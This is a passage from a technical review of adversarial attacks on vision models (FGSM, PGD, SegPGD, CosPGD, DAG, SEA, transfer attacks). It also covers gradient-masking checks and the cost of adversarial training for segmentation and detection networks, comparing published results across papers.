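In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot, using greyscale images of 40 × 50 pixels. The models had no defence, but some were so confident that their gradients rounded to zero. For one ResNet-20, the gradient was zero at the first attack step for all 1,000 test images.

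They attacked the models with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It followed the gradient of either the cross-entropy or the difference between the two class scores. The gradient of the score difference doesn't vanish when the model is confident. The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-20 models, one trained only on clearly blank and clearly filled bubbles, and the other also trained on artificial marks near the borderline.

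| Accuracy under attack | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 | ε = 64 | ε = 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bubbles only, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear bubbles only, score difference | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
| With borderline marks, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| With borderline marks, score difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

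With cross-entropy, both models fail the check at a budget of 255 levels, and the second model's accuracy even rises as the budget grows from 4 to 16. Using the score difference instead lowers both models' accuracy to 0% at 255.

However, the corrected attack affects the two models very differently at small budgets. The model trained on clear bubbles still withstands it at 8 levels, so its apparent robustness there may be real. The other model has no robustness even at 4 levels. Failing the check at 255 levels therefore proves that the attack is broken, but doesn't measure how robust the model is.

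Passing this check proves little, because an attack that can change each pixel by up to 255 levels can succeed even with bad gradients. No DDCAT evaluation reports the check, but it would be worth running on segmentation networks. A constant prediction can still score a few points of mIoU on segmentation, so the attacker should aim for a score below that.

Mahmood and colleagues believe they were the first to see masking in undefended classifiers. Arnab and colleagues had already found signs of it in an undefended segmentation network with a conditional random field.

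### Do transfer attacks beat white-box attacks?

A white-box attacker can use any perturbation within the budget, including one computed on another network. If that transferred perturbation does more damage than one computed on the model itself, the model's gradients or the attack's loss must be unreliable for finding damaging perturbations.

Xu and colleagues published the numbers needed for this check but didn't comment on them. They computed BIM perturbations on adversarially trained DeepLabv3 networks and applied them to PSPNet on VOC:

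| mIoU on VOC, PSPNet | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, white-box | 68.1 | 44.5 | 27.9 |
| Standard adversarial training, transfer | 56.5 | 51.3 | 44.9 |
| DDCAT, white-box | 75.6 | 47.9 | 33.8 |
| DDCAT, transfer | 61.5 | 53.4 | 46.1 |

At two steps, the transfer attack does more damage to both networks, by 11.6 and 14.1 points. These differences are several times the standard deviations between runs. At four and six steps, the transfer attack is weaker, as is normal. The gradients seem to be misleading at two steps, and a few more steps seem to get past the misleading region. This fits the idea that the networks learned to resist the first steps of their training attack. On Cityscapes, the effect is much smaller, between almost nothing and about 3 points.

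At a hundred steps, DDCAT passes the check. When Gu and colleagues attacked a DDCAT-trained DeepLabv3 on VOC with perturbations computed on a PSPNet, its mIoU was 14.87, compared with 10.98 under a direct attack. Yet CIRA+ broke the Cityscapes DDCAT network almost completely. The dataset and architecture differ, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a network can pass this check and still have weaknesses that PGD misses.

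A failed transfer attack is especially weak evidence that the gradients are sound, since the perturbation may fail because the two networks have little in common. The check is more informative when the tester computes perturbations on several networks similar to the target, ideally including an undefended copy of the same architecture.

### When the checks disagree

*Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, 2026) reports a case where a longer attack seems weaker but transfer attacks reveal nothing. The paper tests EMS-YOLO, an object detector built from spiking neurons, which send on/off signals over several time steps. These signals have no useful derivative, so training uses a smooth substitute for the gradient, which makes it reasonable to suspect masking.

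At ε = 8, ten steps of PGD lowered EMS-YOLO's mAP from 52.8 to 4.2 on the 0 to 100 scale, while a hundred steps of APGD lowered it only to 5.6. More steps should do more damage, so a weaker result from the longer attack can be a sign of gradient masking. But perturbations computed on other detectors did almost nothing to EMS-YOLO, and Kang and Baek conclude that masking isn't the cause.

The conclusion is plausible, but the transfer result isn't the best argument for it. The other detectors differ from EMS-YOLO in several ways, and perturbations computed on EMS-YOLO didn't affect them either, so transfer between these models may just be poor in general.

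The attack minimized the sum of the detector's confidence scores, so its success is better judged by how many detections it removed than by mAP. PGD with ten steps removed 29% of the detections, and APGD with a hundred steps removed 89%. PGD left most of the boxes, but with the wrong positions or labels, which happened to lower mAP slightly more than APGD did.

A tester should therefore compare attacks with different numbers of steps by the loss they optimise before comparing them by mAP or mIoU. If more steps improve the loss but not the score, a mismatch between the loss and the score is a more likely cause than masking. The difference between 4.2 and 5.6 mAP may not be meaningful anyway, since the detector's clean mAP varied by up to 3 points between runs.

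## How do repeated steps overcome these obstacles?

An iterative attack takes a small step, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. This helps when the loss curves strongly or when many outputs compete for one perturbation. It doesn't help when the loss has little to do with the score, as with YOLOv4's localization and classification losses. It helps only sometimes against misleading gradients, for instance when the region where they occur is small enough to cross in a few steps.

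### What a fresh gradient adds

Recomputing the gradient after each step lets the attack correct for curvature. In the two-value example, the iterative attack reversed the direction of one value after one step and reached the highest loss in the box.

Recomputing the gradient also updates each pixel's weight in it. With two classes, a correct pixel with a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.047 in the cross-entropy gradient, so it has little influence on the first step. If the early steps happen to lower its margin to 1, its weight rises to 0.27, and at a margin of 0 it is 0.5. Correct pixels therefore influence the attack more as they come closer to flipping. FGSM uses only the weights from the clean image, where most correct pixels are far from flipping.

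An iterative attack can also reverse an earlier step, which matters most when raising an input value would increase the loss at about half the pixels and decrease it at the rest. At ε = 8, the first step of PGD with a step size of 2.5 levels moves each value by less than a third of the budget, and if the next gradient has the opposite sign, the second step undoes the first.

Together, these changes let the attack reach combinations of signs that differ from the first gradient's, provided it has enough steps to reverse its early moves. Suppose that ε = 8, that the attack takes ten steps from the clean image, and that the first gradient moves one input value up when it should go down. With steps of 1 level, the value can reach −8 only if its gradient changes sign after the first step. With steps of 2.5 levels, it can move the wrong way for three steps and still reach −8. Ten-step attacks with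 larger steps may do more damage partly for this reason.

Nobody appears to have measured how much each of these effects contributes on a segmentation network. One test would be to run PGD with every pixel's weight fixed at its clean-image value, while the rest of the gradient changes as usual, and compare the results with ordinary PGD. The difference would show how much the changing weights matter.

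### Why ordinary PGD still wastes effort

Once pixels have flipped, the changing weights hinder the attack, because a misclassified pixel's weight keeps rising towards 1. Suppose an attack has flipped 90% of an image's pixels, and the true class has a probability of 0.05 at those pixels and 0.7 at the rest. The flipped pixels have a total weight of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 and the others 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so the pixels that the attacker still needs to flip supply about 3% of the weight.

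Gu and colleagues argue that PGD needs many steps on segmentation networks because each step makes only a little progress on the pixels that are still classified correctly. Ten steps are usually enough on undefended networks at ε = 8, so this slow progress matters mainly when the budget is small or the network has had adversarial training.

### Attacking only what is still correct

The oldest remedy is to drop a target from the loss once the network gets it wrong. Xie and colleagues did this in their 2017 attack, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). For each image, DAG assigns every target a wrong label in advance. At each step it finds the targets that the network still classifies correctly and computes

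r = sum over these targets of ( ∇f_wrong − ∇f_true )

x ← x + 0.5 · r / max|r|

where f_true and f_wrong are the network's scores for the true label and the assigned wrong one. These are the scores before the softmax, so a target's confidence doesn't affect its weight. A target leaves the sum as soon as its prediction is wrong, even if the network hasn't chosen the assigned label.

DAG also differs from PGD in that it follows the gradient itself instead of its sign, so at each step the most sensitive input value moves by half an intensity level and the others move less. It sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, and stops when the network no longer classifies any target correctly or when it reaches its step limit. On average it needed 32 and 54 steps for two segmentation networks and 41 and 47 for two detectors, and it reached the step limit before finishing on fewer than 1%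 of images.

The perturbations were small. For segmentation, the root mean square change was less than half a level per colour value, though some values changed more. By comparison, an FGSM perturbation with a budget of 8 changes nearly every value by 8 levels.

DAG's segmentation scores should be interpreted carefully because Xie and colleagues left background pixels out of the attack to keep the implementation simple. After the attack, their four networks scored between 3.98 and 4.18 mIoU. If the background class kept an IoU of 80%, it would contribute 3.8 points to the average over 21 classes, so most of the remaining score may come from pixels the attack did not target.

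DAG faces a further problem with the detectors Xie and colleagues attacked, which propose candidate boxes and then classify them. DAG keeps attacking the original set of candidates, but the perturbed image produces a new set, which the network may classify correctly. To make the errors carry over, they relaxed the filter on overlapping candidates, which raised the number of candidates about tenfold. The attack did more damage with the denser set.

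They didn't compare DAG with PGD, which did not yet exist under that name, so their results give no gain at equal step counts.

### SegPGD and CosPGD

Gu and colleagues found that ignoring wrong pixels completely lets some of them recover. Their attack, SegPGD, therefore brings these pixels back gradually. At step t of T it uses PGD's update with the loss

(1 − λ) · (sum of Lᵢ over correct pixels) + λ · (sum of Lᵢ over wrong pixels)

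λ(t) = (t − 1) / 2T

divided by the number of pixels. In a ten-step attack, λ is 0 at the first step, 0.25 at the sixth and 0.45 at the tenth. A wrong pixel's loss therefore counts for nothing at first, a third as much as a correct pixel's at step six, and about four fifths as much at the end. Two curved schedules with the same starting point worked about as well as this straight line, but fixed values of λ didn't reliably improve on PGD.

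Agnihotri and colleagues object to the sharp division between correct and wrong pixels. A pixel near the boundary can switch sides at each step, and its weight jumps every time. Their attack, CosPGD, multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. The label has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, so the update is

x ← clip( x + α · sign ∇ Σ cᵢLᵢ )

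cᵢ = pᵢ / ‖pᵢ‖₂

where the pᵢ on top is the probability of the true class and ‖pᵢ‖₂ is the length of the whole list of class probabilities. The factor cᵢ is near 1 for a confidently correct pixel and near 0 for a confidently wrong one.

The table compares the weights for a pixel with two classes, which measure how strongly the pixel affects the attack's gradient per unit of margin. For CosPGD, the calculation treats cᵢ as a constant when differentiating.

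| Probability of the true class | PGD | DAG | SegPGD, step 1 of 10 | SegPGD, step 6 of 10 | CosPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (correct) | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0075 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 (correct) | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.225 | 0.28 |
| 0.3 (wrong) | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 (wrong) | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

CosPGD concentrates on pixels near the decision boundary, on either side. This should help keep newly misclassified pixels from flipping back, without focusing on those that are unlikely to do so. Like SegPGD, it does little to flip the most confident correct pixels, which only DAG weights fully.

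If the attacker also differentiates cᵢ, as the formula is written, CosPGD behaves differently. With two classes, the product cᵢLᵢ peaks when the true class's probability is about 0.4 and falls towards zero below that. The attack would then raise the true class's probability at badly misclassified pixels. These pixels would move back towards the decision boundary and stay wrong by a smaller margin.

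Agnihotri and colleagues support their claim of stability with a theorem that a small change in a pixel's prediction can change cᵢ only by a proportionally small amount, so cᵢ can't jump as SegPGD's weights do. This doesn't guarantee smooth progress, because the attack uses the sign of the total gradient, which can flip after an arbitrarily small change. Their plots are better evidence of stability, since they show that the gradient changed least from step to step under CosPGD.

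CosPGD also works on models that output continuous values, because it doesn't need a prediction to be either right or wrong. Agnihotri and colleagues tested it on optical flow, where a network estimates how each pixel moves between two video frames. When the target was zero motion everywhere, 40 steps of PGD left parts of the original estimate visible, such as the bark of a tree, while CosPGD brought more pixels close to the target.

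### What the "convergence analysis" establishes

Gu and colleagues say their "convergence analysis" shows why SegPGD creates more effective perturbations than PGD in the same number of steps. They sensibly measure progress by the share of misclassified pixels instead of the loss.

The argument concerns the first step. Pixels that the network gets wrong on the clean image will nearly all stay wrong, because small perturbations seldom correct natural mistakes. SegPGD's first step considers only the correct pixels, so it should flip more of them than PGD's, which also tries to make the wrong ones worse. (The printed formula for this step has a plus where it needs a minus, so taken literally it would lower the loss.)

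This is plausible on average but not always true. Suppose a wrong pixel A has a margin of −4, a correct pixel B has a margin of 0.5, and four other correct pixels each have a margin of 2. Raising one input value by 1 lowers the margins of A and B by 1 and raises the other four by 1. B has a weight of 0.38 and the other four together have 0.48, so SegPGD lowers the value, and no pixel flips. PGD also counts A, which has a weight of 0.98, so it raises the value, and B flips. PGD ends this step with two wrong pixels and SegPGD with one.

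For the later steps, Gu and colleagues argue only that favouring correctly classified pixels early and treating all pixels almost equally at the end should flip more of them. They then plot the share of pixels still classified correctly at each step on adversarially trained networks, and this share is lower under SegPGD than under PGD. This gives a reason to expect an improvement and measurements that show one, but they do not bound how fast either attack progresses or prove that either reaches a maximum.

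### How much do the new weights gain?

On undefended networks at ε = 8, PGD already brings mIoU close to zero, so other attacks can improve on it by only a few points. Gu and colleagues plot results for PGD and SegPGD on eight networks and find SegPGD stronger for the same number of steps. Agnihotri and colleagues report that, after 100 steps against DeepLabv3 on VOC, mIoU is 6.79 under PGD, 2.69 under SegPGD and almost 0 under CosPGD.

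But when Gu and colleagues attacked the same architecture with the same budget and step size, PGD100 reduced mIoU to only 2.85. The two papers' PGD scores differ by 3.9 points, almost as much as the 4.1 points SegPGD gained over PGD in Agnihotri's test. Differences between trained copies of a network, or in how the researchers prepared the images, can evidently matter about as much as SegPGD's weighting.

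A better attack can still help by finding the correct robustness ranking in fewer steps. With SegPGD, PSPNet looked more robust than DeepLabv3 at three steps but less robust from five steps onwards. CosPGD already showed DeepLabv3 as more robust at three steps.

Whether CosPGD is stronger than SegPGD is in dispute. Croce and colleagues ran both for 300 steps on six networks at three budgets each. SegPGD reduced pixel accuracy more in all 18 cases and mIoU more in 17, with one tie. On their most robust VOC network at ε = 12, mIoU fell to 15.8 under SegPGD and 26.4 under CosPGD. They tested their only undefended network at budgets of at most one level, so their results don't directly contradict Agnihotri's result at 8 levels, but they make it hard to claim that CosPGD is stronger in general.

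The most recent attack of this family, by Song and colleagues in 2026, targets correct pixels below a rising confidence threshold, which at step t is

τ(t) = 1 − 0.2 · e^(−0.8t)

This reaches 0.91 after one step, 0.98 after three and 0.996 after five, so the gradual spread from weak pixels to strong ones is nearly over by the fifth step. After that, the attack resembles cross-entropy on all the correct pixels, with foreground pixels weighted 0.7 and background pixels 0.3.

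Song and colleagues report less than 3 mIoU on VOC after ten steps, while PGD10 left their undefended networks with 8.60 and 8.11. They list α as 0.001. If this is the step size on the 0 to 1 scale, ten steps change a pixel value by at most 2.55 levels, less than a third of the stated budget. The comparison would then show which attack makes faster progress in small steps. With steps ten times as large, Gu's PGD10 left DeepLabv3 with 4.36 mIoU, so part of the advantage may disappear when PGD can use its whole budget.

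### Several losses instead of one

Evaluations since 2023 increasingly attack each image in several ways and keep the worst result. Croce and colleagues combine three attacks in their Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), each with its own loss:

- Masked cross-entropy counts only the pixels that are still correct.
- Balanced masked cross-entropy also divides each pixel's loss by the number of training pixels in its class. This targets mIoU, because a class's IoU can never exceed the share of its pixels that are correct.
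- The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. It has an upper limit, and a pixel's weight falls to zero as the probability of its true class does.

Croce and colleagues' results seem to contradict Gu's finding that an attack shouldn't ignore pixels that are already misclassified. Masked cross-entropy ignores them, yet it gave the lowest pixel accuracy of any single attack in 11 of the 18 cases. The difference may come from the optimiser. SEA uses APGD, which adjusts its step size during the attack, and smaller steps later on should make flipped pixels less likely to recover. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that recovery is a risk with this loss.

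Masking helps less when few pixels have flipped. On the robust VOC network at ε = 4, where every attack left about 89% of pixels correct, SegPGD did slightly more damage than masked cross-entropy, reducing mIoU to 64.8 compared with 65.9. At ε = 12, masked cross-entropy did much more damage, reducing mIoU to 10.3 compared with 15.8 for SegPGD.

SEA also lets the perturbation temporarily exceed its final budget, ε. Croce and colleagues noticed that attacks sometimes got stuck whichever loss function they used, so they run the first 30% of the steps with a budget of 2ε, the next 30% with 1.5ε and the last 40% with ε, projecting the perturbation into the smaller box each time the budget shrinks. With 300 steps in total, this almost always did more damage than a single run at the final budget or three restarts of 100 steps. The larger budget presumably lets the attack get around places where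 the loss would stop rising inside the smaller box.

The clearest example of PGD overstating robustness is the published DDCAT network for VOC, a PSPNet. These are its scores at ε = 8:

| Attack on the DDCAT PSPNet | Gradient evaluations per image | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| PGD (Gu and colleagues) | 10 | 28.46 |
| PGD (Gu and colleagues) | 100 | 10.51 |
| CosPGD (Croce and colleagues) | 300 | 3.2 |
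| SegPGD (Croce and colleagues) | 300 | 1.3 |
| Masked cross-entropy (Croce and colleagues) | 300 | 0.0 |
| SEA (Croce and colleagues) | 900 | 0.0 |

The table has no 300-step PGD result, so it doesn't separate the effect of better losses from that of more steps. SEA cut the network's score to 0.1 mIoU even at ε = 2, which shows that a network that seemed to keep more than a third of its clean score had no robustness.

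Attacks also differ in strength against robust networks. Croce and colleagues trained a network with a ConvNeXt backbone, starting from an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier. At ε = 8 on VOC, its mIoU was 47.3 under CosPGD, 41.4 under SegPGD and 34.6 under SEA. An undefended network with the same backbone fell from 77.2 to 0.6 under SEA at ε = 1.

### Features and minimum perturbations

The CIRA+ attack by Halmosi and Jelasity, which broke the Cityscapes version of DDCAT, disturbs the backbone's features as well as the final labels. This can help when the gradient through the last layers is unreliable. Attacking only the features also takes less computation per step, since the attacker can skip the layers after the backbone.

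Halmosi and Jelasity also used minimum-perturbation attacks. These set a target for the damage, such as 99% of pixels mislabelled, and search for the smallest perturbation that reaches it, whereas the usual attacks maximise the damage within a fixed budget. On one randomly chosen image, a minimum-perturbation attack called ALMAProx made an undefended PSPNet mislabel 99.18% of pixels without changing any value by more than 0.28 levels. Saving the image with whole-number pixel values would erase this perturbation, but the result still shows that a well-aimed attack can succeed with a small fraction of the usual budget of 8 levels.

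The following year, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, tested 22 adversarially trained networks with ten attacks. Four came from an earlier version of SEA, each with a different loss, two were DAG with different step sizes, two were minimum-perturbation attacks, and two were their own. They did not include CIRA+. They shrank any perturbation that exceeded the budget of 8 levels to fit within it.

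Every network trained with clean images as half of its training data classified at most 0.51% of pixels correctly under attack. These included networks trained with SegPGD, which Gu and colleagues had found more robust than PGD-trained ones. Gu and colleagues' PSPNet, trained with seven-step SegPGD, kept 19.23 mIoU on VOC under PGD100. Halmosi and colleagues retrained the SegPGD networks because the originals weren't public, and their PSPNet scored 0.02.

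No single attack was best for every network and image. Against an undefended PSPNet, minimising the cosine similarity between the network's scores and the correct label map was the best attack on about half of the VOC images. Against the smaller of two ConvNeXt networks from Croce and colleagues, the Jensen–Shannon loss was best on 46% of images.

Ordinary cross-entropy did better than its poor reputation suggests. Halmosi and colleagues ran it for 200 steps with the Adam optimiser, and it was the best of ten attacks on two thirds of the images for a Cityscapes PSPNet trained only on SegPGD images. It also cut the mIoU, averaged over images, of a DDCAT-trained DeepLabv3 from 49.6 to 1.1. In the earlier tests, 120 steps of the same kind had left a DDCAT-trained PSPNet with a score of 12.96. The tests differ in architecture, settings and scoring, but the new result makes it less likely that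 cross-entropy alone explains why PGD missed DDCAT's weakness.

The way researchers average the score can also hide damage. Under the ten attacks, the smaller ConvNeXt network scored 32.8 mIoU with all the pixels in the dataset pooled, but 13.2 with mIoU computed for each image and then averaged. Halmosi and colleagues found that the attacks often erased small objects but left the large ones, which dominate the pooled count.

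### What extra steps cost and where they stop paying

For the 500 Cityscapes validation images, FGSM needs 500 gradient evaluations, PGD10 needs 5,000 and SEA needs 450,000. The evaluation by Halmosi and colleagues uses up to 2,000 gradient evaluations per image, not counting its two minimum-perturbation attacks. The weights in SegPGD and CosPGD add almost no computation to each step.

On undefended segmentation networks at ε = 8, ten or twenty steps are enough. Adversarially trained networks need more, but adding steps of the same attack isn't always the best use of computation. Croce and colleagues found that extending SEA from 300 to 500 steps per loss improved the attack too little to justify the extra computation. Changing the loss or temporarily enlarging ε helped more than adding steps.

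Adding more attacks to SEA also seems to lower scores only slightly on the networks SEA was designed to test. The smaller ConvNeXt network scored 34.6 mIoU under SEA in Croce's evaluation and 32.8 under all ten attacks in Halmosi's. The two evaluations resized images differently, so even this small drop may not come from the additional attacks.

Steps cost most in training, where the attack runs on every batch. A k-step attack makes training about k + 1 times as expensive as ordinary training. Croce and colleagues trained the same ConvNeXt network on VOC with different numbers of attack steps and passes through the data (epochs), starting from an ordinary ImageNet backbone:

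| Training (Croce and colleagues) | Relative cost | mIoU under SEA, ε = 4 | mIoU under SEA, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps, 50 epochs | 150 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 5 steps, 50 epochs | 300 | 59.0 | 28.2 |
| 2 steps, 300 epochs | 900 | 59.6 | 16.6 |
| 5 steps, 300 epochs | 1,800 | 64.8 | 35.1 |

Relative training compute is the number of epochs times (k + 1), where k is the number of attack steps. In the short training run, going from two steps to five doubled the compute and raised robustness from none to a fair amount. Training for more epochs with two-step attacks took three times as much compute as the five-step run, but gave about the same score at ε = 4 and a much lower one at ε = 8. Starting from a robust backbone took less compute than either, and reached 60.8 mIoU at ε = 4 and 21.0 at ε = 8 with two steps and 50 epochs.

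## When does a single step match or beat an iterative attack?

More steps don't always do more damage. On YOLOv4, ten steps did no more damage than one when both followed the wrong loss. In Arnab's tests, FGSM and the iterative attack have identical scores at budgets of a quarter and half a level, because Kurakin's rule for the number of steps allows only one at those budgets. At a budget of 1, FGSM did slightly more damage than the iterative attack on VOC, but on Cityscapes two steps did more damage than one on all six networks.

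FGSM seems to win outright in two other cases: on Cityscapes at large budgets, and in transfer attacks.

### Large budgets on Cityscapes

With a budget of 32 levels, FGSM left PSPNet with 2.5% of its clean mIoU on Cityscapes but 27.9% on VOC. Arnab and colleagues had not expected this, and their main figure for Cityscapes also shows FGSM doing more damage than the iterative attack at high budgets. But the figure compares an untargeted single step with an iterative attack aimed at each pixel's least likely class, so the attacks differ in their aim as well as in the number of steps. The supplement has results for all four combinations:

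| PSPNet on Cityscapes, mIoU (clean 74.4) | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, untargeted | 46.0 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| FGSM, least likely class | 51.3 | 39.5 | 16.5 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Iterative, untargeted | 25.4 | 16.4 | 8.9 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| Iterative, least likely class | 36.5 | 26.1 | 16.9 | 11.5 | 8.8 |

When both attacks are untargeted, FGSM's advantage is smaller and starts at a higher budget. At ε = 8, FGSM is slightly ahead of the targeted iterative attack but 7 points behind the untargeted one. At ε = 32, it leads the targeted attack by 6.9 points and the untargeted one by 2.4. This lead extends beyond PSPNet, as FGSM beats the untargeted iterative attack on five of the six Cityscapes networks at ε = 32 and on two of them at ε = 16.

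The iterative attack could have done at least as well, because the box it searches contains the FGSM image. Either its search was inadequate or its loss directed it away from the lowest mIoU. The number and size of its steps are a likely cause. At ε = 32 the attack took 36 steps of 1 level, so a pixel value can reach the edge of the box only if at most two steps go the other way. If the gradient for a value has one sign for 27 steps and the opposite sign for 9, the value ends up 18 levels from where it started, whereas FGSM moves every value by 32 levels unless it reaches 0 or 255 first.

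A better-tuned iterative attack would probably have beaten FGSM. In the *SegPGD* paper, Gu and colleagues reduced another copy of PSPNet to 0.96 mIoU on Cityscapes with ten steps of about 2.5 levels and a budget of 8, while FGSM reached only 1.9 with four times that budget.

The scores at ε = 32 are also too low for the difference to mean much. A lower mIoU doesn't necessarily mean that more pixels are wrong. For example, if road covered 36% of the pixels, labelling everything as road would give an mIoU of only 1.9% over the 19 classes, but 36% of the pixels would still be correct. Arnab and colleagues scored the attacks only by IoU.

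### Is the dataset responsible?

FGSM does much more damage on Cityscapes than on VOC, and a badly tuned iterative attack can't explain that difference. Arnab and colleagues suspect the dataset is the cause. Cityscapes images seem less varied to them, and the labels include "stuff" such as road and sky as well as distinct objects, so training on them might produce weights that are more vulnerable to a single step. They don't test this explanation.

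Their own results show that the difference depends on the budget:

| Share of clean mIoU that PSPNet keeps under FGSM | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 52% | 45% | 38% | 35% | 28% |
| Cityscapes | 62% | 49% | 22% | 4% | 3% |

At perturbation budgets (ε) of 2 and 4 levels, FGSM is less effective on Cityscapes than on VOC for all four networks that Arnab and colleagues tested on both datasets. At ε = 8, it is more effective on Cityscapes for all four. The score on Cityscapes drops sharply between ε = 4 and ε = 16, with no such drop on VOC.

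Perhaps that much noise disrupts the Cityscapes networks whatever its direction. That would explain why PSPNet scores the same under both single-step attacks at ε = 16, and again at ε = 32, even though one attack uses the true labels and the other the least likely ones. At ε = 32, the two attacks give scores within 0.1 points of each other on all six Cityscapes networks, but differ by up to 8 points on VOC. This is only weak evidence, because scores near zero have little room to differ and the two gradients may produce similar patterns. Randomly adding or subtracting 32 levels would be a simple control, but Arnab and colleagues ran only the four gradient attacks.

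The networks differ in more than their training data. Arnab and colleagues trained the VOC version of PSPNet themselves, on one GPU with a batch size of one, and kept its normalisation statistics fixed. For Cityscapes they used a public model and ran it on half-size images, which lowered its clean mIoU from 79.7 to 74.4. The smaller images can't be the whole explanation, because E-Net, a very small network trained on half-size images, scores 1.4 under FGSM at ε = 32 and 2.7 under the untargeted iterative attack.

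The strongest reason to doubt the dataset explanation is that Gu and colleagues found the opposite order in *SegPGD*. At ε = 8, FGSM left their PSPNet with 59% of its clean score on Cityscapes and 48% on VOC. Both Cityscapes networks were trained on the same dataset, so the dataset can't be the only cause. Gu's network might still collapse at ε = 16 or 32, but the paper has no FGSM results above ε = 8.

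### Attacks computed on another network

FGSM's advantage in transfer is better supported, at least against plain iterative attacks. Arnab and colleagues computed perturbations on a single-scale Deeplab v2 with a ResNet backbone, then applied them to two networks with VGG backbones:

| Share of clean mIoU kept at ε = 8 | Deeplab v2 (ResNet), the source | Deeplab v2 (VGG) | FCN8s (VGG) |
|---|---|---|---|
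| FGSM, untargeted | 37.7% | 66.9% | 65.8% |
| FGSM, least likely class | 35.1% | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| Iterative, untargeted | 18.6% | 86.3% | 86.0% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 15.5% | 86.3% | 84.9% |

The iterative attacks leave the source network with about half the score that the single-step attacks leave, but the single-step attacks do much more damage to the other two networks than the iterative ones. The aim of the attack makes almost no difference here, so the cause must be the number of steps or something that changes with it.

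FGSM transfers better than iterative attacks but still not well, since FCN8s keeps two thirds of its score on transferred FGSM images. He, Zhang and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation* that neither FGSM nor PGD transfers well between segmentation networks. CRF-RNN is an exception, as FGSM images made using FCN8s damaged it more than those made using CRF-RNN itself, probably because CRF-RNN masks its gradients.

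The usual explanation for why iterative attacks transfer poorly is that they overfit to the source network, much as a network can overfit to its training data. The first gradient may depend mostly on features that many networks share, such as the texture of fur or the edge of a car. Later gradients make corrections that suit the source network's particular weights. These corrections do more damage to the source network but may not help against another network, and may even weaken the attack there.

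Perturbation size is another possible cause. Arnab's iterative attack took ten steps of 1 level at ε = 8. If the gradient for a pixel value has one sign for seven steps and the opposite sign for three, the value moves a net 4 levels, half as far as under FGSM. Size alone can't be enough, since FGSM perturbations computed on half-size images, with the same budget, left FCN8s with 94.7% of its score. But of two perturbations with equally good patterns, the larger one should transfer better.

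### Does a longer attack overfit?

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer*, tested the overfitting explanation by measuring transfer throughout an attack. Transfer began to worsen after about five steps when the source model was PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, but it had not worsened even after 10,000 steps when the source was FCN8s with a VGG backbone.

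Taking many steps therefore doesn't always cause overfitting. Gu and colleagues attribute the overfitting to ResNet's shortcut connections, and found that attacks computed on ResNet classifiers also overfit more than those computed on VGG classifiers. They suggest that segmentation makes the problem worse because a gradient averaged over many pixels describes the source network more accurately. But averaging alone can't be enough to cause overfitting, since the attack on FCN8s also averages over pixels and doesn't overfit.

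In these tests, perturbations also transferred poorly after only one or two steps. Each step moved a pixel value by about 2.5 levels, a third of the budget, so this result isn't evidence against FGSM, which uses the full budget in one step. The tests didn't include a full-length step, so they don't show whether FGSM would beat the best iterative perturbation.

Some long attacks transfer very well. *SegPGD* reports an experiment in which 100 steps of PGD were run on an adversarially trained PSPNet and the resulting adversarial examples were applied to an adversarially trained DeepLabv3, reducing its mIoU on VOC to 15.98. FGSM did far less damage even when computed directly on an adversarially trained DeepLabv3, leaving its mIoU at 46.78. It probably helped the transfer that the two networks had the same backbone design and kind of training.

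A shared architecture doesn't guarantee that attacks transfer, however. *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (2018) reports that targeted attacks rarely transferred among three networks with the same architecture but different starting weights. Forcing a second network to produce a particular wrong map is presumably much harder than just making it fail.

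### Iterative attacks designed to transfer

Gu and colleagues (2021) argue that overfitting is only part of the problem, because transfer from FCN8s was limited even without it. They also attribute the limited transfer to segmentation networks recognising objects at several scales. Their dynamic scaling method randomly resizes the image and its label map at every step, so that the perturbation has to work at many sizes.

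With PSPNet as the source, an ordinary iterative attack reduced FCN8s on VOC from 69.10 to 44.17 mIoU, and dynamic scaling reduced it to 19.95, or 29% of the clean score. Under Arnab's transferred FGSM, FCN8s kept 65.8% of its clean score. The source networks and training differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a suitable iterative attack can beat a single step at transfer too.

Other methods try to keep the attack from following each new gradient too closely. He and colleagues adapted several of them from image classification, including one that adds up past gradients:

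g ← μg + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

x ← clip( x + α · sign(g) )

μ sets how much the earlier gradients count. Counting them reduces the influence of a single unusual gradient on the direction. The version by He also computes each gradient slightly ahead of the current image, in the direction of the accumulated gradient. *TranSegPGD* (2023) instead changes the loss in two stages and varies the step size during the attack.

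*SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) computes its attack on partly masked copies of the image. To make each copy, it divides the image into 16 cells, keeps one random rectangle in each, and blacks out the rest. Each of the ten iterations uses five copies. The masking is meant to weaken context smoothing, and varying the copies is meant to keep the perturbation from depending on the features that one network relies on most.

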